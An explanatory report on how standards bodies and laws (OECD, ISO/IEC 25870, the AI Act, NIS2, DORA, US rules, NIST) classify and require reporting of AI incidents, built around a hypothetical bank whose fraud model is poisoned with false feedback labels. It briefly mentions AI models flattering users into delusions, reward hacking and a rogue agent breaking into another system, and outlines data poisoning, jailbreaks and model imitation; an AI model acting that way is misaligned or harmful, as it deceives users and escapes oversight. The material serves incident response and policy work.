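The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is turning the OECD list into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, at the OECD's request. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements that is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's 29. The largest group of elements describes harm. The draft may change, since ISO still lists the project as under development and Garris gives 19 October 2027 as the target date.

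The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system "that results or can result in harm". This definition covers near misses, which the OECD would call hazards. The draft does not set criteria for when an organisation should report an incident, or to whom. So whichever form the bank used, the law or a contract would determine whether it had to report its alarm.

The table compares how the formats would treat three versions of the bank's case. The entries are interpretations of the definitions.

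| Format | Unexplained drift alarm | False feedback that led to losses | Broken feed that led to losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues | Not yet an incident, since nobody knows of any harm or attacker | AI security incident | Unclear; it meets the definition but has no attacker |
| OECD list and ETSI container | Hazard, if harm is plausible | Incident, with the attack described only in free text | Incident |
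| Draft ISO/IEC 25870 | Incident, if it can result in harm | Incident | Incident |

A count of "AI incidents" could thus include all three versions or only one. The OECD and ISO definitions include the uncertain case because they don't distinguish attacks from faults, so a bank could not tell from a high count under either definition how much of its budget to spend on security.

### What security teams miss in these forms

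*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's website, argues that missing information about attacks could keep the security community from adopting the framework. Its authors worked with Bieringer and others on the position paper *Mind the Gap*, so they have a stake in a separate security format.

Their argument is based on how security teams decide what to publish. If attackers already know about a weakness, a public warning mostly helps defenders. If hardly anyone knows about it, criminals may learn how to use it from the warning, so the team may prefer to keep quiet until a fix is ready. To decide, the team needs to know how easily somebody could exploit the weakness and which other products share it. The OECD list doesn't cover either point well. It has an optional field for steps to reproduce an incident, but attackers could follow those steps if they appeared in a public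 report.

The article also concedes that if security specialists demanded detailed attack records for every case, a report about a robot that injured a worker would have many empty fields, and the facts about the injury would be harder to find. It therefore proposes that standards bodies could either add security fields that apply only when a case involves an attack, or flag security incidents and handle them through a parallel process.

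Under either solution, someone has to decide whether a case involves an attack. The article sorts its examples into accidental incidents and intentional ones "caused by an attacker", which works for a finished news story but not for a drift alarm. It recommends a clear path for moving a case from "AI safety incident" to "AI security incident" when evidence of a weakness emerges. Conditional fields would suit the bank better, because the analyst could add the attack details to the existing report. With parallel processes, somebody would have to move the case to another team's system, and both teams might count it.

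### What editors disagree about

In July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues counted more than 16,600 entries in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and more than 1,500 in the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference probably comes from the databases' methods. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and that its definition of an incident differs slightly from the AI Incident Database's. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, which accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event".

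Most of these collections depend on news reports. If a bank quietly removes false labels from a fraud model, no journalist will hear about it, so the incident won't appear in them. In the comparison by Bieringer and colleagues, the only collection built from anonymous reports had 32 entries.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of the editors' work in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. They reviewed more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes that annotators had applied to about 200 incidents each. The developers of the CSET scheme, which describes harm, repeatedly improved its definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions to focus annotators on the essential details. This reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because their cultural and personal experience differed. Paeth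 and colleagues don't give a figure for the remaining variation.

Annotators had particular trouble with harm that can't be observed directly. A broken arm leaves a medical record, but they often could not tell whether a loss of dignity or a violation of rights had occurred or had only been possible. The coders who tested the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues also disagreed most about harm, so the difficulty isn't limited to one form.

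Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. In a scandal over childcare benefits in the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and an editor could count one incident or one for every family. The bank would have the same choice if the fraudsters submitted false labels for six weeks and the bank retrained its model on each week's batch. The database's editors have proposed "variants" for cases that share the same system, causes and kind of harm. The bank could then record one week as the incident and link the other five to it as variants.

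Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that an editor can't get from information that no longer exists, such as destroyed logs. They conclude that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, and that a database should record its uncertainty. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme already does so by labeling entries "known" or "potential", and editors can change these labels later.

However, that scheme's procedure may make annotators agree for the wrong reason. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) recommends that annotators consult earlier, similar incidents when a report has few technical details. This is efficient and will tend to make labels consistent, but if an annotator wrongly labelled the first unexplained drift case as poisoning, others may follow the precedent and make the same mistake. The "potential" mark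 limits the damage only if people who count the cases pay attention to it.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three of the incidents it cites might not qualify as AI incidents under some definitions. It also notes that people classify incidents and harms differently depending on their exposure, abilities and understanding, and it recommends regular audits of the databases. An audit could easily catch duplicates and missing fields, but it would help less with a disputed cause, because the auditor would be reading the same incomplete news report as the editor.

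### How much agreement is enough?

Studies with fixed categories usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two coders would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a preprint about failures in how developers measure AI systems, reports a kappa of 1.00. Its author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on every one. The preprint discloses that the engineer had written one of the works it cites. Even without that connection, 20 matches out of 20 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%.

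Perfect agreement can also hide a weakness in the categories. Two of the 20 incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Both coders chose "legal liability", which describes the consequence, when they could have chosen "hallucination", which describes what the model did. Counting hallucinations from these labels would miss both cases.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a more reliable result, based on 156 failures in systems that run AI models for customers. Two people first labelled about a fifth of the incidents using draft rules, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. When the team relabelled a sample of 31, about 90% of the labels matched, with a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

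The rulebook and the short list of causes probably explain much of this agreement, and other organisations could easily copy both. But the list's four categories covered only failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations, so nobody had to decide whether a failure was an attack.

That decision is hard to test because attacks are rare. Suppose two analysts at the bank review 100 drift alarms and each marks two different ones as attacks. They agree on 96 of the 100, but chance alone would produce about 96% agreement, so kappa is roughly zero. If they had marked one alarm in common, they would agree on 98 and kappa would rise to about 0.49. The bank would learn more by listing every alarm that either analyst called an attack and checking how many both had marked.

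## What does the chosen category change in law?

The category an organisation chooses can decide whether it has to report a case, to which authority, and how soon. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is whether an AI system's failure led to serious harm. Under the NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors such as energy and transport, the test is whether an event compromised data or services. A US law of 2022 covers only events that happen without lawful authority. The AI Act's reporting duty doesn't cover the bank's fraud model, whatever set off the drift alarm, but other rules may require a report.

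### How the AI Act and NIS2 define an incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a "serious incident" occurs when an AI system malfunctions, or an incident affects it, and one of these harms results, whether directly or indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
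- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act does not separately define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider, usually the system's developer, stated in its technical documentation. The examples include misclassifications and "significant drops in accuracy", so drift can meet this part of the definition even without an attacker.

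Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls becomes less accurate because callers start to mention a new housing estate. If an ambulance then arrives late and a patient suffers lasting injury, this could be a serious incident even though nobody attacked the system. If somebody poisoned the same system but its engineers removed the false records before anyone was hurt, there would be no serious incident. Drift that harms nobody is a matter for routine monitoring. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, Spain's AI supervisory agency covers ageing training data in its guide to monitoring and has a separate guide to serious incidents.

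The malfunction must also have caused the harm. Under the draft, this means that the harm would probably not have occurred without the malfunction. Indirect causes count, such as a wrong image analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Harm from users' unexpected errors does not count, but harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse does, which would likely include false answers on an unchecked feedback form.

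Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single system with a single failure. They give the example of falsified data that enters networked AI systems on a power grid and causes cascading outages. The draft's test can fail in such a case if either of two corrupted systems would have caused the outage alone. Each provider could then deny that its system was the cause, because the outage would have happened even if that system had worked properly.

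NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on computer networks. The definition requires neither an attacker nor harm to a person. Companies must report only "significant" incidents, which cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), the AI Act focuses on whether AI caused a failure, whereas NIS2 applies whatever the technical cause.

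Ransomware that shuts down the emergency centre's telephones is therefore an incident under NIS2 but not under the AI Act, because no AI system failed. The inaccurate call rankings are harder to classify under NIS2. The centre's records are correct and its service is running, so the rankings are an incident only if the "integrity" of a service includes accurate predictions. Readings of ISO's definition differ on the same question.

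The draft says a severe disruption that a provider has reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. But for AI systems that run critical infrastructure, it limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because other laws already require reports of disruptions. An outage could therefore be a serious incident that nobody has to report under the AI Act.

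Providers also have to judge how serious a harm is, and *AI Act Incident Notification* questions whether they can do this uniformly. The draft says that property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious. That threshold works for a car but not for stolen savings, where the draft's other factors, such as the effect on somebody's livelihood, are more useful.

### How quickly does an organisation have to report?

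The table includes the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law for financial firms. DORA's reporting rules apply to banks instead of those in NIS2.

| Duty | First report | What starts the clock | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | Awareness of the serious incident | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
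| AI Act, Article 55 (largest general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point in the article | Possible corrective measures |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 | Awareness of a significant incident | Final report within a month of the notification |
| DORA, Article 19 | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Classification and awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, final report a month later |
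| US reporting act of 2022 | Within 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | Updates when there is substantial new information |

All these time limits start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, not on the day of the attack. If somebody planted false data in 2025 and the victim discovers the damage in 2027, the limits start in 2027. A drift alarm is only an indicator, so it will not usually start a time limit by itself, but it may if the bank already knows that payments are going wrong.

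Article 73 does not make entirely clear when its 15-day limit starts. The provider must report immediately after establishing that the system is linked, or is reasonably likely to be linked, to the harm, and "in any event" within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. Suppose the provider of the call-ranking system learns on 1 March that accuracy has fallen and on 3 March that a patient was seriously injured, but connects the two only on 30 March. If awareness means knowing both facts, the last day to report was 18 March. If it means knowing that one caused the other, the provider must report at once on 30 March and has until 14 April at the latest. The words "in any event" favour the earlier date, because they would add little if the limit began only after the provider had found the link.

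A cautious provider can report early, because the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. The draft guidance recommends this when it is still unclear after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible.

### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Article 73 of the AI Act has formally applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, but providers probably have no AI systems to which they must apply it before December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the start date of Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, unchanged. It postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring,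 and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of new regulation, lists incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in many regulated products. This follows the wording of the start dates but is hard to reconcile with the rest of the act. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules in Article 6 that make a system high-risk are in a postponed section. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that those rules start only in 2027 and 2028.

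A further obstacle is that Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption will generally cover systems sold today, although systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It also raises the question of whether retraining counts as a significant design change, since a model can behave differently after it learns from new data while its design stays the same.

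The Omnibus's treatment of machinery also supports the later date. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73, among others, to the separate machinery law by 2 August 2028, with the stated aim of aligning them with the start of the high-risk rules. That timing would be odd if lawmakers thought incident reporting for AI in products had begun two years earlier. The law firm advisory *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise describes transparency, not incident reporting, as the main new duty from August 2026. None of this binds a court, so a provider with a serious case in 2026 has good reason to ask the authority before deciding not to report.

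The European Commission's guidance on serious AI incidents was due by 2 August 2025. It released a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the final guidelines to take effect in August 2026. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's page still offered only the draft, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft has gaps, including lists of examples that end in a placeholder, and leaves parts of the overlap with other reporting laws for later.

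### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 already places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the category for the most capable models. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, and to national authorities where appropriate. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the start dates as 2 August 2025 for new models and 2 August 2027 for those on the market before the earlier date.

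The category is less settled than the duty to report. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them, so the draft guidance refers model providers to separate Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. Under that code, the deadline depends on the type of incident. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, but 15 days to report serious harm to property. The Commission has also published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

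*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The two companies' numbers will be comparable only if both use the same definition of an incident.

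### Is fraud detection a high-risk use?

Annex III lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. The bank's model falls under that exception and isn't part of a regulated product, so Article 73 doesn't apply to it now and won't in December 2027, whether the cause is holiday spending, false feedback or a broken feed.

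The category's legal effect depends on the model's purpose. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* says that a system is not high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. If the bank began using its fraud scores to decide who gets a loan, it would be evaluating creditworthiness and could no longer rely on the exception. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to credit models.

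Even for a credit model, the bank would rarely report a financial loss under the AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance applies this limit to financial firms. If criminals poisoned a credit model and the bank lost two million euros on bad loans, it would not report this under the AI Act. But if ordinary drift led the same model to reject nearly everyone from certain neighbourhoods, the bank might have to report it, because the draft gives that kind of exclusion as an example of a reportable breach.

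### What the bank would report under DORA

DORA covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a financial firm's computer systems and harm its data or services. The firm has to report an incident only if it is "major". To be major, an incident must affect a critical service and either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or cross at least two other thresholds. These include a loss of more than 100,000 euros and damage to data that hinders the firm's business.

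If 200 of the 800 payments that lost their flags were fraudulent and the bank had to refund them at an average of 600 euros each, it would lose 120,000 euros. Damage to the feedback labels could cross a second threshold. A broken feed that let the same payments through would cause the same loss, and the bank would have to report that failure too if the corrupted data hindered its business.

The type of attack can still matter. The fraudsters used their own accounts and the proper form, so it is doubtful that this was a malicious intrusion. Without one, the bank would need to find that the incident met two other thresholds. If the fraudsters had broken into the label database, the intrusion could be enough by itself, even before the bank knew what it had lost.

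### The US reporting act

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 covers critical infrastructure, which includes financial services. Its definition of an incident resembles the one in 44 U.S.C. § 3552, including the words "without lawful authority", but leaves out events that only threaten to damage a system. A reportable incident must also be substantial. The act's examples include a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on the safety of operational systems, disruption of business, and unauthorised access through a compromised supplier.

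CISA must decide in a final rule which companies and incidents the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act covers. It proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and then set a new target of May 2026. The act's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents does not apply until a final rule takes effect, so a US bank needs to check the rule's status before relying on that limit.

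US banking regulators adopted a stricter deadline in 2021. A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to. The rule's definition of an incident requires actual harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability but doesn't mention lawful authority, so a broken feed could qualify even if the 2022 act excluded it.

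### The bank's alarm under both laws

The entries below are interpretations, and the US column assumes that a final rule covers the bank.

| Cause | DORA | US act of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday spending | No incident | No incident |
| False feedback | Incident; report if major | Report if the damage is substantial and the false answers count as unauthorised |
| Broken data feed | Incident; report if major | Probably no report, because nobody acted without authority |
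| Cause unknown | Report if the known effects already make it a major incident | No report until the bank reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred |

The two laws differ most when the cause is unknown. The bank can establish under DORA that corrupted data have cost it 120,000 euros without knowing who or what corrupted them, but under the US act it needs some reason to believe that somebody acted without authority.

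Suppose the alarm sounds at 9:00 on Monday. At 15:00 on Wednesday, investigators find the linked accounts and the losses, and the bank classifies the case as a major incident. The bank's first DORA report is due by 19:00 that evening, if the bank could not reasonably have recognised the incident earlier. A US report would be due by 15:00 on Saturday. Under NIS2, an energy company in the same position would have to send its early warning by 15:00 on Thursday.

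### Can the organisation correct its report?

None of these laws requires an organisation to establish the cause before its first report. The early warning under NIS2 must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and the final report gives the likely root cause. DORA's form also leaves the root cause to the final report, and a bank can reclassify an incident as non-major if it finds that the incident never met the criteria. The US act requires an update when substantial new or different information becomes available. Under Article 73, the complete report can supply a cause missing from the first.

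"Undetermined" is therefore an acceptable answer in an early report, provided the organisation keeps the evidence it needs to replace that answer later. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before changing the AI system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting a training dataset as an example of such a change. A bank that routinely retrained a credit model every week could break this rule unless it saved the old labels and model first.

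## Should machine-learning incidents have their own taxonomy?

Security specialists disagree about whether machine-learning incidents fit the schemes they already use. Some would keep the existing categories and add a few fields, while others want a separate scheme for attacks on AI. NIST plans to divide its response guidance by kind of incident. All these approaches could handle the bank's case once investigators have confirmed the false feedback, but they would treat the unexplained alarm very differently.

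### Extending the existing categories

The existing concepts are broader than they may look. Musser and colleagues take their definition of a vulnerability from a guide by CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The guide covers coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it. The guide defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. It lists design decisions and "environmental changes" among the causes, along with software defects.

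The bank's feedback form fits this definition as written. The bank expects truthful answers, which is at least an implicit policy, and the form's design lets fraudsters give false ones. Even drift can fit, if a change in customers' habits creates a weakness that criminals could exploit.

Musser and colleagues point out that people have attacked learning systems for decades, trying to evade spam filters and manipulate recommendation algorithms. They don't consider flaws in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, "different in kind" from other vulnerabilities. This supports extending existing taxonomies, although it doesn't show that security teams recorded attacks on spam filters well.

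Most participants in the 2022 workshop agreed that researchers, security staff and AI organisations should "actively experiment" with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI vulnerabilities. They also recommended that specialists in attacks on AI consult people who work on bias and robustness, and that US agencies explain how AI security fits into their current rules. They saw no need at the time to amend anti-hacking laws. These recommendations favour adapting existing processes, but they are not evidence that the adaptations will work. The participants avoided sweeping legal changes partly because most known attacks had taken place in laboratories, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 have weakened that reason.

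Musser and colleagues also describe differences that an extended record would have to cover. A model's flaws depend on its training data, so engineers may not be able to predict them before training. If the operator retrains often, a flaw may disappear in one version and return in another, but an ordinary ticket lists a flaw as present until somebody fixes it. For a fraud model with weekly versions, the ticket would need fields for the model and dataset versions. It would also need a status such as "mitigated", because Musser and colleagues expect operators to reduce many risks they can't remove and to keep the affected systems online.

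An incident response life cycle is only a sequence of work, so a team can prepare, detect, contain and recover in the usual order and still have no suitable category for what it finds. Some incident responders still favour the established approach. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, called the four-phase life cycle in NIST's SP 800-61 "proven" in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), and added that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans.

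A shared vocabulary also helps CISA compare incident reports from different organisations and warn other likely targets. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) describes a new version of the agency's reporting form, which uses terms from ATT&CK and includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider.

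CISA would be more likely to notice that one gang had poisoned the fraud models of five banks if all five banks used the same terms in their reports. Under the current questions, one bank might report its model's false answers as trickery and another as hacking. An extra question, such as "Did the incident change a model or its training data?", would let CISA link the five reports while keeping them in its general collection.

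### The argument for a separate scheme

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, argue that applying existing methods to AI security reporting is "doomed to fail". In their view, general AI incident reports describe harm but omit attackers and the weaknesses they exploit, while cybersecurity reports cover attacks but were developed around software flaws. The paper lists seven ways in which AI security differs from software security.

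One difference is what is worth reporting. Most attacks on AI work against many kinds of model, so other banks would learn little from a report that one bank's model can be poisoned. They would learn more from a report of how criminals had poisoned it. Because catalogues such as ATLAS already list known weaknesses, Bieringer and colleagues want AI security reports to show which of them attackers exploit.

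The number of incidents could also become a problem. An attacker may need only a new input, and there can be hundreds of ways to construct one. In conventional security, a serious disclosure involves engineers, security staff, lawyers and press officers. If a chatbot's operator faced 1,000 jailbreaks a day, spending even one hour of staff time on each would take 1,000 hours. Bieringer and colleagues concede that conventional incidents are still more common. For AI, they propose simple reports and "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. Batches would also give developers time to add other protections where they can't repair the model itself.

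Trade secrets make AI reports harder to check. An outside researcher can often inspect the software named in a CVE record, but a company may refuse to release its model or training data. The paper suggests that the company identify the root cause and reproduce it on an independent model. For example, if a certain string makes a private language model repeat sensitive training data, researchers could try the same kind of string on a public model.

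The bank could do something similar by training a small model on public transaction data and adding false labels from a group of invented accounts. If the model then missed more fraud, other banks would have reason to check their own feedback. The demonstration would not prove that false labels caused this bank's losses. The bank would also have to find the right cause first, which Bieringer and colleagues say may be hard or impossible.

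Differences in how models are stolen and used also support more detailed categories. A thief can copy a model file, or send the model thousands of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Practitioners tend to record both as a leaked model, but stronger access controls would help against copying and query limits against imitation. A model that confuses red with green is also far more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples, so a report has to name the application as well as the model.

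These are good reasons to collect different information, but weaker reasons to abandon the existing schemes, because most of that information, including the model version, the application and the attacker's steps, could go in extra fields on an existing form. The paper borrows its definitions of weakness, vulnerability, attack and incident from cybersecurity, and it calls five of the eight shortcomings it discusses "simple". It later concedes that it is still undetermined whether gradual adaptation could manage AI security incidents, which is a much more cautious position than "doomed to fail".

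The argument for a separate taxonomy is strongest for disclosure between companies, where secret models and unfixable flaws are hard to handle with procedures that assume a repair. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent third party to monitor AI security reporting and give guidance. Such a body could be useful even without its own taxonomy.

A separate scheme would help the bank less on the first morning. Bieringer and colleagues limit their paper to incidents "caused by attacks", and ideally want each report to establish a root cause. They ask for more information than a CVE record contains, but also want reports to be easy to write. They suggest reusing existing documents such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training and limits. A model card could give the fraud model's name and version, but the bank's analysts would still have to trace the labels themselves.

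### NIST's plan to divide its guidance

NIST published Internal Report 8621 on 2 November 2026. NIST says the report summarises a workshop on 14 May that brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and other groups. The US government's AI Action Plan had directed NIST to work on standards and response strategies for AI incidents.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, whose current edition is the 2025 guide by Nelson and colleagues. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. In its slides for the workshop, NIST had already proposed two separate workstreams, one on attacks on AI and the other on harm from misuse and malfunction, "particularly to national security and public safety". The slides' examples of malfunction include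 invented facts, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing the intended task.

The best argument for the division is that a secure system can still do harm. When ChatGPT began to flatter its users in 2025, for example, there was no intruder to remove or stolen password to change. Nelson describes SP 800-61 as guidance for cybersecurity incidents, and a Part B would let NIST cover such failures without broadening the definition of "cybersecurity incident". Security teams could then keep their existing definition and the statistics that depend on it.

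MeriTalk quotes Internal Report 8621 as warning that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The warning is compatible with Saul's praise for the four phases, because an incomplete procedure can still work for the cases it covers.

According to ExecutiveGov, the participants asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for documenting and reporting them. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists a consistent AI taxonomy among the needs raised at other NIST workshops in 2026. Choosing consistent terms is harder than agreeing that they are needed. For instance, somebody still has to decide whether "drift" is a type of incident or only a symptom.

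NIST has not committed to a Part B, and MeriTalk reports that the plan's scope may change with feedback and that the road map has no deadlines. Part A might not list categories, since the 2025 edition leaves that to each organisation. NIST also plans related guidance on incidents involving training data, models, agents, infrastructure and suppliers, but has not settled the details.

The planned work on logs might help the bank more than the division into parts. NIST may update SP 800-92, its log-management guide, to cover events in a model's life cycle, forensic evidence, and the origin of data and models. The bank could use such records to find out who supplied its labels. Otherwise, it might never learn whether Part A or Part B applied.

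The two parts would also overlap. National Law Review notes that a rogue agent breaking into another company's system can cause both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. The developer might then follow Part B while the victim follows Part A.

Legal liability could distort the choice between the parts. According to slides published by NIST from a workshop talk on the AI Incident Database, recording accidents and malfunctions is "politically challenging" because safety data also matter in product liability. A company needs a list of its product's failures to improve it, but an injured customer could use the same list in court. If the cause is uncertain, the company may prefer to describe itself as the victim of an attack. Governments also have an interest in collecting records of malfunctions because they use many AI systems, according to the same talk.

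### How each approach handles an open case

The table applies the three approaches to the practical problems the bank would face. Its entries are interpretations, because nobody has yet run the three side by side.

| | Existing categories with added fields | Separate scheme for AI security | Guidance divided by kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of unknown cause | Possible if the form accepts "undetermined" | Outside a scheme that covers only attacks | Nobody knows yet which part applies |
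| Reclassification after investigation | The analyst updates the same record | The case may move to another system | The case may move to another team and procedure |
| Comparison with past years | Old totals continue, but the new fields have no history | Attacks on models may drop out of the old totals | Security totals continue, and malfunctions start a new series |
| Burden on analysts | A few more questions per case | A second form to learn and maintain | Two sets of procedures, though one form may be enough |

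Suppose the bank records 60 security incidents in each of two years, including four attacks on models each year. If it moves those attacks to a separate scheme in the second year, the total in the original scheme falls from 60 to 56, and managers may think security has improved by about 7%. If the bank enters them in both schemes and somebody adds the totals, the result is 64. Using the same case number for an incident in both schemes would prevent the double count.

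With an added field, the total stays at 60 and the bank can report the four attacks on models separately. The earlier records would lack the field, but an analyst could reread all 60 and fill it in within ten hours, at ten minutes per record. If a record has too little detail, the analyst should mark the field "unknown".

Under divided guidance, the bank might also begin to record 25 malfunctions a year that it used to treat as maintenance. If it combined them with the 60 security incidents, its total would rise to 85 even though its systems had not changed. It should therefore publish the two figures separately.

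NIST could solve the problem of unknown causes with one short procedure for the first hours of every AI incident. Responders would save the model and its data, limit the harm, and choose Part A or Part B only when they had evidence for it. Reclassifying an incident would also take less work, because the first steps would remain valid under either part.

The burden depends mostly on how many alarms an organisation reports. Help Net Security reports that CISA expects its form to take 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. The organisation in the earlier invented example had 51 drift alarms in 50 weeks, only one of which came from an attack. Reporting them all would take about 25 hours. If each alarm required two forms of that length, the total would be 51 hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms.

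### The bank's alarm in five separate fields

An incident record could keep the symptom, suspected cause, confidence, affected asset and effect in separate fields, so that analysts don't have to choose a category early. The record below is an illustration, and no standards body has adopted it. Low confidence means the suspected cause fits the alarm but nothing else supports it. Medium means at least one check supports it, and high means independent evidence has confirmed it.

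| | Monday, 9:00 | Monday, 16:00 | Wednesday, 15:00 | Wednesday of the next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Drift alarm | A frozen copy of the model still flags 2.0% of this week's payments | Linked accounts supplied many recent labels, and customers have lost money | Investigators confirm that the labels are false; a test model trained without them flags 2.0% |
| Symptom | Share of flagged payments fell from 2.0% to 1.2% | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
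| Suspected cause | Holiday spending, false feedback or a broken feed | The same three | False feedback | False feedback |
| Confidence | Low for each | Medium for false feedback, low for the others | Medium | High |
| Affected asset | Fraud model | Fraud model | Feedback labels and fraud model | Feedback labels and every model version trained on them |
| Effect | Unknown | 800 fewer flags in every 100,000 payments; harm unknown | Loss of about 120,000 euros | The same loss, and damaged integrity of the labels, model and outputs |

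The symptom stays the same even if the explanation changes, so the bank can count how often the flagged share fell in any year and later work out what proportion of those alarms came from attacks. It needs that proportion to judge the next alarm. Analysts should add a dated entry for each change and keep the old one, so that an auditor can see what the bank knew on Monday and when its view changed.

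If the cause were instead holiday spending, the frozen and current models would agree on Monday afternoon, and the logs would show a jump in the number of payments. The analyst could enter holiday spending as the cause with medium confidence, and raise the confidence to high if a sample of payments showed no unusual fraud. The effect would be "none". The case would close without becoming a security incident, but it would stay in the statistics as a false alarm.

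If a feed broke, the affected asset would be the feed, and possibly any training data that had come through it, instead of the model. The effect might still be a loss of 120,000 euros. The bank could then compare the damage from faults with the damage from attacks, which would be difficult if each case had only a single category.

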